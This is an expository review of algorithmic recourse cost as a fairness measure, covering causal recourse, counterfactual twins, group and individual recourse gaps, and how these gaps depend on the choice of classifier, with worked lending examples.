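# Recourse cost as a measure of fairness: its dependence on the classifier, and what follows for procedural and individual fairness

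## The dispute and the concepts needed to judge it

Recourse cost is the least a rejected person would have to change about themselves for an automated decision system to accept them. Banks, employers and courts use such systems to help decide on loans, jobs and bail. Some researchers judge a system's fairness partly by this number. They argue that a system is unfair if women must raise their income by twice as much as men to reverse a refusal, even when it refuses both groups at the same rate.

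Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant who earns a salary of $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so the lender turns her down.

The rule shows how much more she must do, since either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would be enough. But neither the rule nor her two figures show how much she has already done. She may have inherited the $25,000, or saved it over six years while working her way up from a much lower wage. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this the "identical CVs" problem, in which two people have the same record although one had to work far harder for it.

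Her required effort is what she would still have to do, and her past effort is what she has done so far. Much of the research on fair recourse calls required effort simply "effort". Nguyen and colleagues object to this, using several technical ideas that the same applicant can illustrate.

### Classifiers and recourse cost

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that accepts or rejects people based on their features, the recorded facts about them. "Model" on its own means the same thing. A classifier h takes a list of features x and returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). With X₁ for salary and X₂ for balance, the lender's classifier is h(x) = sign(X₁ + 5·X₂ − 225,000), and it accepts anyone whose total X₁ + 5·X₂ is exactly 225,000. The decision boundary is the set of points where the decision flips. A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which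 decisions should not discriminate.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave recourse its first formal treatment in machine learning. They define it as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a "fixed model", so the classifier stays put while the person moves. For a rejected person with features x, the recourse cost r(x) solves a minimisation problem:

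r(x) = min cost(a; x), subject to h(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ F(x).

Here a is an action, a list of changes to the features, and F(x) is the set of actions available to that person. The set excludes changes nobody can make, such as growing younger or losing a doctorate. The cost function assigns a cost to each action. Ustun and colleagues require only that doing nothing has zero cost and that a larger change never has a lower cost than a smaller one. A person has no recourse if no action in F(x) would move them across the decision boundary. A classifier that uses only unchangeable features leaves every rejected applicant without recourse.

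Recourse cost therefore depends on both the decision boundary, which determines how much change is needed, and the cost function, which assigns a cost to that change. If every dollar of change costs the same, the applicant's lowest-cost option is to save another $5,000. If a dollar saved is six times as hard to come by as a dollar of extra salary, the $25,000 raise has the lower cost, even though the lender has changed nothing.

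### Causal models and counterfactual twins

The calculation so far lets salary and balance change independently. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out that they rarely do in practice. In their example, people looking for a home save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise also increases their balance.

A structural causal model represents such links as a set of equations, one per feature. The equation for feature Vᵢ has the form Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the feature's direct causes and Uᵢ for an unobserved background factor. In the example, the equation for the balance is X₂ := 0.3·X₁ + U₂. The applicant's salary accounts for $22,500 of her balance, which leaves U₂ = $2,500 for everything else about her that affects it. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance rises to $28,000 and her total reaches $225,000, so she needs a raise of only $10,000 rather than the $25,000 that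 seemed necessary.

The same machinery can describe the applicant as she would have been with a different protected attribute. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) calls this hypothetical person the counterfactual twin. To extend the example, suppose that men earn $5,000 more than women solely because of their sex, so that X₁ := 65,000 + 5,000·A + U₁, with A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women. Constructing her twin takes three steps.

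1. Infer the background factors from what the lender knows about her (the literature calls this abduction). Her salary implies U₁ = $10,000, and her balance implies U₂ = $2,500.
2. Change the attribute, from A = 0 to A = 1, and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute the features. The twin earns $80,000 and has $26,500 in the bank, for a total of $212,500.

The lender would refuse the twin too, but the twin would need a raise of only $5,000 to get the loan, half of what the applicant needs.

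All of this depends on the equations, which nobody observes directly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, concede that specifying them is a strong assumption. Some philosophers go further and doubt that one can change a person's race or sex in a model while holding the rest of the person fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports the argument that being male may partly consist in things like being steered towards mathematics, in which case the attribute cannot be cleanly separated from the features it is supposed to cause.

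### Counterfactual fairness and individual fairness

Kusner and colleagues built a fairness criterion on these twins. A classifier is counterfactually fair if a person and their counterfactual twin receive the same decision. Their formal version allows for uncertainty about the background factors. It requires, for every decision y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute, that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

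Ŷ is the decision, the arrow marks the attribute value set in the model, and both sides of the equation use the same evidence about the same person. When the background factors are known exactly and the classifier is deterministic, the equation reduces to the form used by von Kügelgen and colleagues, h(v) = h(v_a(u)), where v is the person's full record and v_a(u) is the twin's.

The lender refuses both the applicant and her twin, so this pair passes, but the lender's rule as a whole fails. Under the equations above, every woman's twin has a total $12,500 higher than hers, so a woman with a total of $215,000 is refused while her twin would get the loan, even though the rule does not use sex as an input. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer that charges more for red cars. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of one racial group who drive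 no more dangerously than anyone else. The insurer overcharges that group even if it ignores race.

Individual fairness, in the sense that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the term, compares two people instead of a person and a twin. The idea is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 70 percent chance of a loan. The requirement is that for every pair of people x and y,

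D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures the distance between the distributions they receive. If D is the difference in their chances of a loan and d(x, y) is 0.1, then a lender that gives one applicant a 70 percent chance must give the other a chance between 60 and 80 percent.

Almost everything depends on the distance d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically supply it. They also stress that many different classifiers can satisfy the same d, and one that gives everybody the same odds always does. They say that deciding where the distance should come from is one of the hardest parts of the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar gap in the old maxim that like cases deserve like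 treatment, because people who accept it still disagree about which likenesses matter.

The identical CVs are an example of that disagreement. If d includes only salary and balance, the distance between the heir and the saver is zero, and the lender must treat them the same. If d also includes past effort, the distance is greater than zero, and the test allows the lender to treat them differently but does not require it.

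Both tests concern individuals, which causes confusion. Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness an "individual-level definition". It is one in the sense that one checks it person by person, but it doesn't use a measure of distance between people.

### The three claims

Researchers commonly treat recourse cost as effort. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that recourse brings "agency and effort" into the study of fairness. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the cost of recourse as the effort a person needs to change the outcome. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) compare credit-scoring classifiers on five datasets. They treat the distance from a rejected applicant to the nearest acceptable profile as a reflection of "physical or financial effort".

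Nguyen and colleagues describe recourse cost as counterfactual effort, since it concerns what a person would have to do. They want to measure what people have already done, and they propose a formula based on how someone's income or arrest record has changed over the years. In an appendix, they grant that recourse-based fairness metrics are important but give three objections to calling recourse cost "effort".

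They first point out that recourse can vary with the AI model, because a different model has a different decision boundary. They hold that effort should be "model-agnostic" and depend only on each individual's personal history. If the lender raises its threshold from $225,000 to $250,000 overnight, the extra savings the applicant needs go from $5,000 to $10,000, though her past hasn't changed. The claim combines an observation about how recourse cost behaves with a view about what "effort" ought to mean, and one can accept the observation without the view.

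Nguyen and colleagues next argue that recourse cannot be used in Dwork's test, because recourse is well defined only for people with bad outcomes and the test has to compare everybody. Suppose the distance d is based on recourse anyway, and two people have very similar recourse. Recourse must then be defined for both, so both received the same bad outcome, and the pair passes automatically. (They write "both good" here but evidently mean "both bad", since they have just said that recourse is defined for bad outcomes.) On this argument, the test could never detect an unfair decision between two people who are similar under d.

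Finally, Nguyen and colleagues dispute the name of a criterion that von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed, "individually fair causal recourse". It requires that a person's recourse cost would have been the same had they belonged to a different protected group. The applicant's case fails this test because her twin needs half the raise that she does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues modelled the criterion on counterfactual fairness and wanted it to be stricter than a comparison of group averages, since favourable and unfavourable treatment can cancel out within a group. Nguyen and colleagues object that the criterion defines no distance between individuals. They consider it closer to procedural fairness, by which they mean that a protected attribute should not affect a quantity of interest, here the cost of recourse. The word "procedural" has other meanings, but their claim relies on this one.

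### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

The claim about the classifier depends on the term "model-agnostic", but uses it differently from the recourse literature, where it usually describes a method. The practitioners' survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) applies the term to explanation methods that run on any model and use only its inputs and outputs.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) offers a clear example, though a slightly looser one because its procedure needs the classifier written out as a program. The procedure translates the classifier and a distance function into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any profile within a given distance of the person receives the opposite decision. It shortens the distance if such a profile exists and lengthens it otherwise, repeating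 the check until it has found the nearest one to within a chosen error. The same steps work for decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks.

The solver's answer still applies to only one classifier. Karimi and colleagues let the solver choose from all profiles x with f(x) ≠ f(x̂), where f is the classifier and x̂ is the person's profile. A different f can change this set, and with it the distance from x̂ to the nearest profile in the set.

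Nguyen and colleagues use "model-agnostic" in a stronger sense. They apply it to their effort measure because the measure's definition does not refer to any classifier's output. Someone's income in each of the last four years is a model-agnostic quantity in this sense, since the four figures stay the same when a bank replaces its scoring system. The procedure of Karimi and colleagues works with any classifier, but the quantity it produces is not model-agnostic. When Cavus and Yardimci write of "model-agnostic, black-box settings", they also mean methods, and each distance they report is to one particular classifier's boundary.

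## How to compute recourse cost and compare it between people and groups

To compute recourse cost, an analyst first decides which features people can change, what each change costs and how the features affect one another. For each rejected person, the analyst then finds the lowest-cost change that would lead the classifier to accept them. Fairness measures usually average these costs within each group and compare the averages. Some choices in these steps can reverse which group appears worse off.

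### Choosing the features, the cost function and the causal model

Karimi and colleagues sort features into three types. Immutable features, such as race, cannot change. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because people cannot set it directly but it moves when their salary or savings change. A bank balance is actionable, since people can pay money into it. Some actionable features, such as age, can move in only one direction. Assuming that features are independent rules out the mutable but non-actionable type, because each feature could then change only directly.

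The cost function matters just as much. If it counts every dollar equally, the applicant in the lender example does better to save $5,000 than to seek the $10,000 raise. Karimi and colleagues instead divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, which makes the recourse cost of the raise about half that of the savings.

To build the causal model, researchers usually start with a diagram of which features affect which, based on expert knowledge, and then fit the equations to data. They also have to specify whether an action replaces a feature's usual causes or adds to them. For example, someone who borrows from family to top up a bank balance will probably keep saving from their salary, so the loan adds to the usual causes of the balance.

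### Distance to the boundary and causal cost

It is possible to do without a causal model. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure recourse as the distance from a rejected person to the decision boundary:

r(x) = min d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = +1.

For a linear classifier with weights w and intercept b, this is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the straight-line distance from x to the decision boundary. Their method can make some features costlier to change than others, but their main experiments give every feature the same cost. They also drop the restriction to available actions, because they want to compare groups rather than advise individuals. The shortest path to the boundary may therefore include changes that nobody can make.

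Gupta and colleagues train classifiers to keep the average of this distance similar for rejected members of two groups. A lender could instead leave the classifier alone and recommend harder actions to the better-off group, but people could ignore that advice and take the easier route. On four datasets about credit and reoffending, their method cut the difference between groups by 51 to 100 percent on the training data, but only by 0 to 55 percent on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent.

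The causal version replaces distance with the cost of an action whose effects spread to other features:

r(v) = min c(θ; v), subject to h(v_θ(u)) = +1.

Here θ is an action that sets one or more features to new values, and v_θ(u) is the person's record afterwards, with the background factors u unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost causal action never has a higher cost than a working action taken from the distance calculation, as long as both are available to the person. For 50 rejected people in a German credit dataset, the distance-based actions had a cost that was on average 39 percent higher for a logistic regression and 65 percent higher for a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the distance-based advice, but only one year under the causal advice, while also borrowing $800 less.

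Ignoring causes can also make recourse look easier than it is. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice farmers who move a paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. The higher ground is colder, so the prediction may not improve.

A small example shows the whole calculation. Let X₁ be income and X₂ savings, in some convenient unit, with A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men:

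X₁ = U₁ + 0.2·A and X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + U₂.

The lender accepts anyone with X₁ + X₂ ≥ 3. People can act only on their income, and the cost is the size of the change they make to it. One woman has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1.

1. Her total is 2, so she is 1 short. If income and savings move independently, she must raise her income by 1, at a cost of 1.
2. Under the causal model, a raise of t also adds 0.5t to her savings. She needs 1.5t = 1, so the cost is 0.667.
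3. Her figures imply U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.5. Her male twin therefore has an income of 1.2 and savings of 1.1, for a total of 2.3. He is 0.7 short and pays 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.467.

She pays 0.2 more than her twin, which is exactly the income advantage that the equations give to men. Had the analyst treated the features as independent when pricing the change, the twin would have paid 0.7 and the difference would have been 0.3. (The straight-line distance of Gupta and colleagues, which lets savings move too, would be about 0.71 for her.)

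### Three ways to measure the gap

Von Kügelgen and colleagues set out three measures of unfair recourse. G_a⁻ denotes the rejected members of group a, and r(G_a⁻) denotes their average recourse cost.

- **Group distance gap:** Δ_dist = max |r_dist(G_a⁻) − r_dist(G_a′⁻)|, the largest difference between any two groups in average distance to the boundary. This is the measure of Gupta and colleagues, extended to more than two groups.
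- **Group cost gap:** Δ_cost = max |r_causal(G_a⁻) − r_causal(G_a′⁻)|, the same comparison with causal cost.
- **Individual gap:** Δ_ind = max |r_causal(v) − r_causal(v_a(u))|, the largest difference between any person v in the data and any of that person's counterfactual twins.

Recourse is called "individually fair" when the individual gap is zero, though Nguyen and colleagues dispute this label. A classifier that uses only features unaffected by the protected attribute can bring the gap to zero under certain conditions.

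The group gaps can be misleading because they compare averages over different people. Suppose a second woman in the example has a total of 2.85. She is 0.15 short, and her recourse cost is 0.1. Her male twin has a total of 3.15, so the lender accepts him. If these two women and their twins are the whole population, the rejected women have an average cost of 0.383, while the only rejected man has a cost of 0.467. The group cost gap is 0.083 and the men appear to be worse off, even though each woman is worse off than her twin. The men's average is higher because it leaves out the accepted man, while the women's average includes his twin, whose cost is low.

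Ustun and colleagues reduce this problem in their study of German loan applicants by comparing men and women with the same true outcome and a similar predicted risk. The cost of recourse could still differ between the sexes, even when the classifier ignored gender.

The individual gap avoids the problem because it compares each person only with their own twins. But it is a maximum, so one unusual person can determine the result for an entire dataset. The average difference between people and their twins is less sensitive to such cases and is worth reporting alongside the gap.

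### Why one kind of fairness does not guarantee another

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that equal group recourse costs do not imply equal individual costs. In their counterexample, each person has a background factor U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature X equals U for people with A = 1 and 1 − U for people with A = 0, and the classifier accepts those with X = 1. It rejects half of each group, and everyone it rejects is equally far from the boundary, so both group gaps are zero. But changing a person's group while keeping U fixed always flips X, so every rejected person would have been accepted, with zero recourse cost, had they belonged to the other group.

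The proof gives an accepted twin a cost of zero, which is reasonable if doing nothing counts as an action. Nguyen and colleagues might object, since they hold that recourse is well defined only for people with bad outcomes. But the result doesn't depend on this zero cost. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone in the example, and the coin flip determines whether a person's recourse costs 1 or 2. If changing groups swaps the two costs, both groups have an average cost of 1.5, but each person's cost differs from their twin's by 1.

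Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fair recourse either. In the counterexample, income relative to the cut-off is X = (2 − A)·U, where U follows a standard normal distribution, and the classifier accepts people whose X is positive. Changing the protected attribute A never changes the sign of X, so it never changes anyone's decision, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. But incomes are twice as spread out in the group with A = 0. A person with U = −1 is 2 below the cut-off if A = 0 and 1 below it if A = 1. Rejected people are on average about 1.6 below the cut-off in the first group and 0.8 below it in the second, so recourse is unfair by all three measures.

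This second proof requires a classifier that outputs only yes or no. If the classifier returned a probability of acceptance, people farther below the cut-off would usually get a lower one, and the person and the twin would no longer receive the same treatment. Lenders do make yes-or-no decisions, though, and two rejected applicants can be very different distances from the cut-off.

Cavus and Yardimci also found in practice that fairer predictions don't guarantee smaller recourse gaps. When they reweighted the training data to make a classifier's predictions fairer, the average gap in distance between groups rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Resampling people near the decision boundary instead improved the predictions and reduced some of the recourse gaps.

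### The Adult case study

Von Kügelgen and colleagues applied their measures to the Adult dataset, a set of more than 45,000 records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split people into eight groups by sex, nationality (US or not) and age (under 38 or not). Their classifier used none of these three attributes and was 78.4 percent accurate. People could change their education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours, but not their marital status.

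The researchers took the causal diagram from earlier work and used neural networks to estimate the equations. They then computed recourse for 10 rejected people from each group and for each person's seven twins.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Group distance gap | 0.89 |
| Group cost gap | 33.32 |
| Average individual gap | 24.32 |
| Largest individual gap | 61.53 |

Distance and cost are on different scales, so the first two figures are not directly comparable. The widest gap by distance is between older American men and older non-American women, whereas the widest gap by causal cost is between older American women and older non-American women, groups that differ only in nationality.

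The largest individual gap in recourse cost was for an older non-American woman who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay. The lowest-cost action the search found for her was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her counterfactual twin, an older American man, could instead get a professional degree at a cost of 5.5.

These numbers depend heavily on the cost function. Her cost of 67 is the difference between 25 and 92 weekly hours. The researchers used raw differences, so an extra hour of work each week counts as much as an extra level of education. In the Adult data, weekly hours run from 1 to 99 and education from level 1 to level 16. Dividing each change by its feature's range, as Karimi and colleagues do, gives her action a cost of about 0.68 and the twin's about 0.37. This reduces the difference from twelvefold to less than twofold, and a new search on that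 scale might choose different actions.

The difference in the kind of action may be more robust. A professional degree would have had a recourse cost far below 67 for her, so presumably the fitted model would still have rejected her with one. But the search tried only 15 values for each feature, so it could have missed a lower-cost action.

### Errors from the causal model and the search

The estimated equations are another source of error. Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this on synthetic data, where they knew the true equations. The results below are for one classifier on data with nonlinear links between features.

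| Causal model | Group cost gap | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 0.12 | 2.41 |
| Linear estimate | 0.30 | 3.77 |
| More flexible estimate | 0.27 | 2.32 |

In the researchers' tests, estimated models sometimes overstated unfairness and sometimes understated it, with no clear pattern. The researchers consider understatement the more serious problem in practice.

The search method can itself create a gap in measured recourse cost between groups. Recourse cost is a minimum, so a search that misses the lowest-cost action overstates it, and may do so more for one group than for another. Cavus and Yardimci compared three search methods on the same classifiers. The simplest returns the nearest accepted person in the data, and it produced significantly larger burdens for disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary search, which can construct new profiles, brought the gap in distance close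 to zero on all five datasets.

They attribute the difference to sparse data. Where a dataset has few people like the applicant, the nearest accepted person may be far away. Their measure is zero whenever the disadvantaged group has the lower average, so it cannot show whether the evolutionary search favours that group. Even so, anyone who finds a gap with a nearest-neighbour search should repeat the calculation with a better search method before attributing the gap to the classifier.

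### Whether accepted people count

The group gaps cover only people whom the classifier rejects. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* that this hides how often each group needs recourse. In their example, two groups are the same size, but the classifier rejects 100 people from one and 1,000 from the other. The total cost is 10 for the 100 people and 100 for the 1,000, so the average is 0.1 in both groups and the usual measure shows no gap.

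They propose averaging over the whole group and giving accepted people a cost of zero, since those people have nothing to change:

C_a = (average cost among rejected members of a) × (share of a that the classifier rejects).

If each group in their example has 2,000 members, the averages become 0.005 and 0.05, a tenfold difference. The formula also corrects the misleading result for the two women and their twins. The women's average stays at 0.383 because the lender rejects both of them, but the men's falls from 0.467 to 0.233.

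Gupta and colleagues define the gap as an average over rejected people, but the formula they give for training divides by the size of the whole group. As written, that formula counts accepted people at zero, although Gupta and colleagues don't say so.

The combined number, C_a, can be the same for a group in which many people face small costs and a group in which a few people face enormous costs. Reporting the rejection rate and the average cost separately distinguishes these groups and shows which measure is causing the gap.

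Barrainkua and colleagues also ask who should bear the cost of recourse. Their "social burden" measure covers only qualified people, such as loan applicants who would have repaid, because if they are rejected, they have to make changes due to the lender's mistake. Social burden is the average recourse cost for qualified people whom the classifier rejects, multiplied by the share of qualified people it rejects.

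They also warn against looking only at gaps, because a gap can be small even when every group is doing badly. They tested a training method that gives more weight to qualified people with high recourse costs. In one test on the Adult data, with groups defined by race, it reduced the burden on the worst-off group from 1.28 to 0.79 but widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.16. Every group was better off, yet comparing only the gaps would have favoured the original classifier.

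### Fixing the effort and comparing success rates

*Equal Improvability* (2022) reverses the usual calculation. Instead of asking how much effort people need, it fixes an amount of effort δ and asks how many rejected people could succeed with it. A classifier passes if the proportion is the same in every group:

P(r(x) ≤ δ | rejected, group a) = P(r(x) ≤ δ | rejected), for every group a.

Only changes that make someone better qualified count. An applicant might sway a classifier by getting married, for example, but that would not make them a better student or borrower.

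The criterion is meant to be less sensitive to outliers than an average. Suppose nine rejected people in one group have a recourse cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 21, while all ten rejected people in another group have a cost of 3. Both groups average 3. With a cost limit of δ = 1, nine people in the first group could succeed and nobody in the second could. With δ = 3, all ten people in the second group could succeed, but still only nine in the first. Someone therefore has to choose δ, and that choice can decide which group looks worse off.

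Equal improvability also leaves out accepted people, so it can mislead in the same way as the group gaps. Comparing the two women and their twins, using causal cost throughout, shows how much the measure matters.

| Measure | Women | Men | Apparently worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost among rejected people | 0.383 | 0.467 | Men |
| Average cost with accepted people at zero | 0.383 | 0.233 | Women |
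| Rejected people who could succeed with δ = 0.4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Men |
| Rejected people who could succeed with δ = 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Women |

An older criterion, bounded effort, measures the rejected people who could succeed as a share of the whole group. This share equals the success rate among rejected people multiplied by the rejection rate. *Equal Improvability* therefore proves that a classifier which satisfies any two of equal improvability, bounded effort and equal acceptance rates also satisfies the third, provided that none of the rates is zero. If acceptance rates differ between groups, a lender cannot satisfy both effort criteria.

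### People who cannot make the change

These measures usually assume that everyone can act on the same features. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It gives each person hard constraints, which specify the features that person can change. It also allows soft constraints, which give some changes a higher recourse cost for one person than for another. For example, a parent with no childcare may be unable to work longer hours, while a colleague might only dislike doing so.

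Their experiments on semi-synthetic loan data show why an average cost can be misleading. They used exact causal equations, required the new profile to be realistic, and measured how often recourse existed as people lost the ability to change certain features.

| Features each person can change | People with recourse | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.078 |
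| 1 | 22% | 0.077 |

Most people lost their recourse, but the average cost hardly changed after the first step. The average covers only those who still had recourse, so it leaves out the people in the worst position. Giving them an infinite cost would make the average infinite too. Equal improvability handles them better, because it counts someone with no recourse as unable to succeed at any δ. An analyst who reports an average also needs to report the share of people without recourse.

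Constraints can also create differences between groups that do not appear in the classifier's inputs. Budde and colleagues assigned each person a race at random, so it affected neither the features nor the true outcome. They let everyone change only two features, which were mostly income and savings for some people and mostly the amount and length of the loan for others. When they gave the first set of options to 90 percent of white people and 5 percent of non-white people, racial gaps appeared in both the cost of recourse and how realistic the recommended profiles were. Women already faced higher costs than men, and non-white women ended up worst off.

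The researchers chose these constraints, so the study shows only how such a gap could arise. To measure its actual size, a lender would have to ask applicants what they can change. Budde and colleagues suggest asking people, before computing any recommendation, to rule out the features they cannot change and rank the others by difficulty.

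## How to test whether the result changes with the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues' first objection starts from the observation that recourse can vary with the classifier. To check how much it varies in a given case, an analyst can replace the classifier, keep everything else the same and recompute the costs. This works because the classifier determines only which profiles are acceptable (those with h(x) = +1). The analyst can choose the available actions, the cost function and the causal model without knowing which profiles those are.

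The classifier also affects a group's average recourse cost by determining which of its members are rejected and therefore counted in the average. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define their gaps in recourse cost for a particular dataset, classifier, cost function and causal model. These parts are harder to separate in practice than the formula suggests, because a lender that collects new data will often retrain its classifier too.

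### Two people and three classifiers

Suppose person P has features (1, 2), person Q has features (2, 1), and the cost of an action is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. Each of the three classifiers below rejects both people.

| Classifier | Cost for P | Cost for Q | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if x₁ ≥ 3 | 2 | 1 | P |
| Accept if x₂ ≥ 3 | 1 | 2 | Q |
| Accept if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

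P, Q and the cost function are the same in every row. If everyone in one group resembled P and everyone in the other resembled Q, the choice of classifier alone would determine which group looked worse off. The usual gap measures would partly hide this because they take absolute values. They would give a gap of 1 for both the x₁ rule and the x₂ rule, although a different group looks worse off under each, so anyone running this test should keep the sign of the gap.

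Accuracy doesn't determine which classifier is the right one to use. Suppose everyone else in the data has the features (3, 3) and repays their loans, while people like P and Q do not. All three classifiers then classify everyone in the data correctly. They differ only on profiles that nobody in the data has, such as (3, 1). People seeking recourse move to such profiles, so two classifiers can make the same decision about everyone in the data and still give different recourse costs.

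### Setting up a fair comparison

A real test needs a list of classifiers that the lender might plausibly have used. Researchers call the models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, define it as all parameter values w whose loss L(w), a measure of prediction error, is within a tolerance ε of the minimum L(ŵ):

R(ε) = {w : L(w) ≤ L(ŵ) + ε}.

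Analysts can rarely list every classifier in the set, so they sample it. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) trained 100 models on resampled versions of the same data and kept those within a loss tolerance of 0.01.

The analyst should use the same search method for every classifier, since changing the method can itself change the gap. It also helps to compute each gap twice, once for the people that classifier rejects and once for the people all the classifiers reject. If the gap in the second group changes with the classifier, the boundary must be responsible, because the people are the same. If the gap changes only in the first group, the cause is who gets rejected.

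### The 2022 simulations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2022. They generated artificial data with a protected attribute A, equal to −1 or 1, and three features:

X₁ := 0.5·A + U₁, X₂ := U₂, X₃ := 0.5·(A + X₁ − X₂) + U₃.

The background factors follow standard normal distributions, and a person's chance of being qualified rises with X₁ − X₂ + X₃. The researchers trained logistic regressions and support vector machines (SVMs, which find the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes), then computed recourse for 50 rejected people from each group. Six of the classifiers were almost equally accurate.

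| Type | Inputs | Accuracy | Group cost gap | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Features and A | 89.5% | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression | Features and A | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| SVM | Features | 89.4% | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression | Features | 89.5% | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| SVM | X₂, U₁ and U₃ | 89.6% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | X₂, U₁ and U₃ | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0 |

On these figures, the choice of classifier changes the group gap by a factor of 1.75 and determines whether there is an individual gap. The best classifier also depends on which gap is being minimised. The SVM that uses the protected attribute has the smallest group gap, but the classifiers with no individual gap have the largest group gaps in the table.

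However, the last two rows are hard to reconcile with the equations. Substituting one equation into another gives X₁ − X₂ + X₃ = 1.25·A + 1.5·U₁ − 1.5·X₂ + U₃, so whether someone is qualified depends partly on A. But X₂, U₁ and U₃ carry no information about A, so a classifier that used only these inputs could be right at most about 80 percent of the time, and its group gap should approach zero in a large sample. The reported accuracy and group gaps suggest that the inputs in the experiment still carried some information about A.

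The other four classifiers are safer to compare. Their group gaps range from 0.44 to 0.61, though with 50 people per group, some of that spread could be due to chance. Their individual gaps are identical, perhaps because the search tried only a limited grid of actions. When the researchers made qualification depend nonlinearly on the features, the same four kinds of classifier were between 90.6 and 91.1 percent accurate, and their individual gaps ranged from 1.00 to 1.65.

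### Newer evidence on equally accurate models

The more recent work uses real data and many more models. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, assembled sets of up to 24 models with similar accuracy and tested whether rejected people could obtain recourse within a fixed cost limit under each model. Cost was measured as the straight-line distance between standardised features. On German credit data, with 24 linear models and a limit of 2, the answer depended on what one required.

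| Requirement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Affordable recourse under one model, averaged over the models | 92.5% |
| Affordable recourse under every model, with a different action for each if necessary | 64.4% |
| One affordable action that works under every model | 57.2% |

An analyst who checked only one of these models would typically conclude that almost everyone had recourse within the limit of 2. But more than a third of the people had none under at least one of the 24 models. With the limit raised to 5, Jabbari's method found an action that worked under all the linear models for 99.7 percent of people. How much the choice of model matters therefore depends on how large a change people can make.

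Jabbari deliberately varied the models in each set, in some cases by training models on only some of the features, and tested only people whom at least half of the models rejected. A lender's own candidate models may disagree less than these did.

The results were less consistent for differences between groups. Differences in success were generally larger when one action had to satisfy every model than when Jabbari averaged over single models. With a higher cost limit, the difference between people under 40 and those 40 or over fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points on one credit dataset. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the difference between men and women rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The confidence intervals were often wide, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their exact size.

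One might hope to escape the problem by computing recourse against all the plausible classifiers at once. Turbal and colleagues do this for linear models by approximating the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid around the best model. Their method looks for the nearest profile x that satisfies

ŵ·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t,

where t is the score needed for acceptance and H describes how quickly the loss grows as the parameters move away from ŵ. The square root is the most that any model in the ellipsoid can lower the person's score. A profile that passes this test is acceptable to all of them.

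The resulting cost still depends on which classifiers are in the set. In the example with P and Q, only profiles with both features at 3 or more satisfy all three rules. P and Q would each have a recourse cost of 3, which closes the gap but is higher than either's cost under any single rule. If the lender excludes the x₂ rule, the minimum cost of satisfying the other two is 2 for P and 1 for Q, so the gap returns.

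By contrast, Cavus and Yardimci found that the type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap between groups in distance (p = 0.058) or in the number of features people had to change (p = 0.836). They compared logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting (the last two combine many decision trees) on their five credit datasets. They conclude that the search method matters more than the model.

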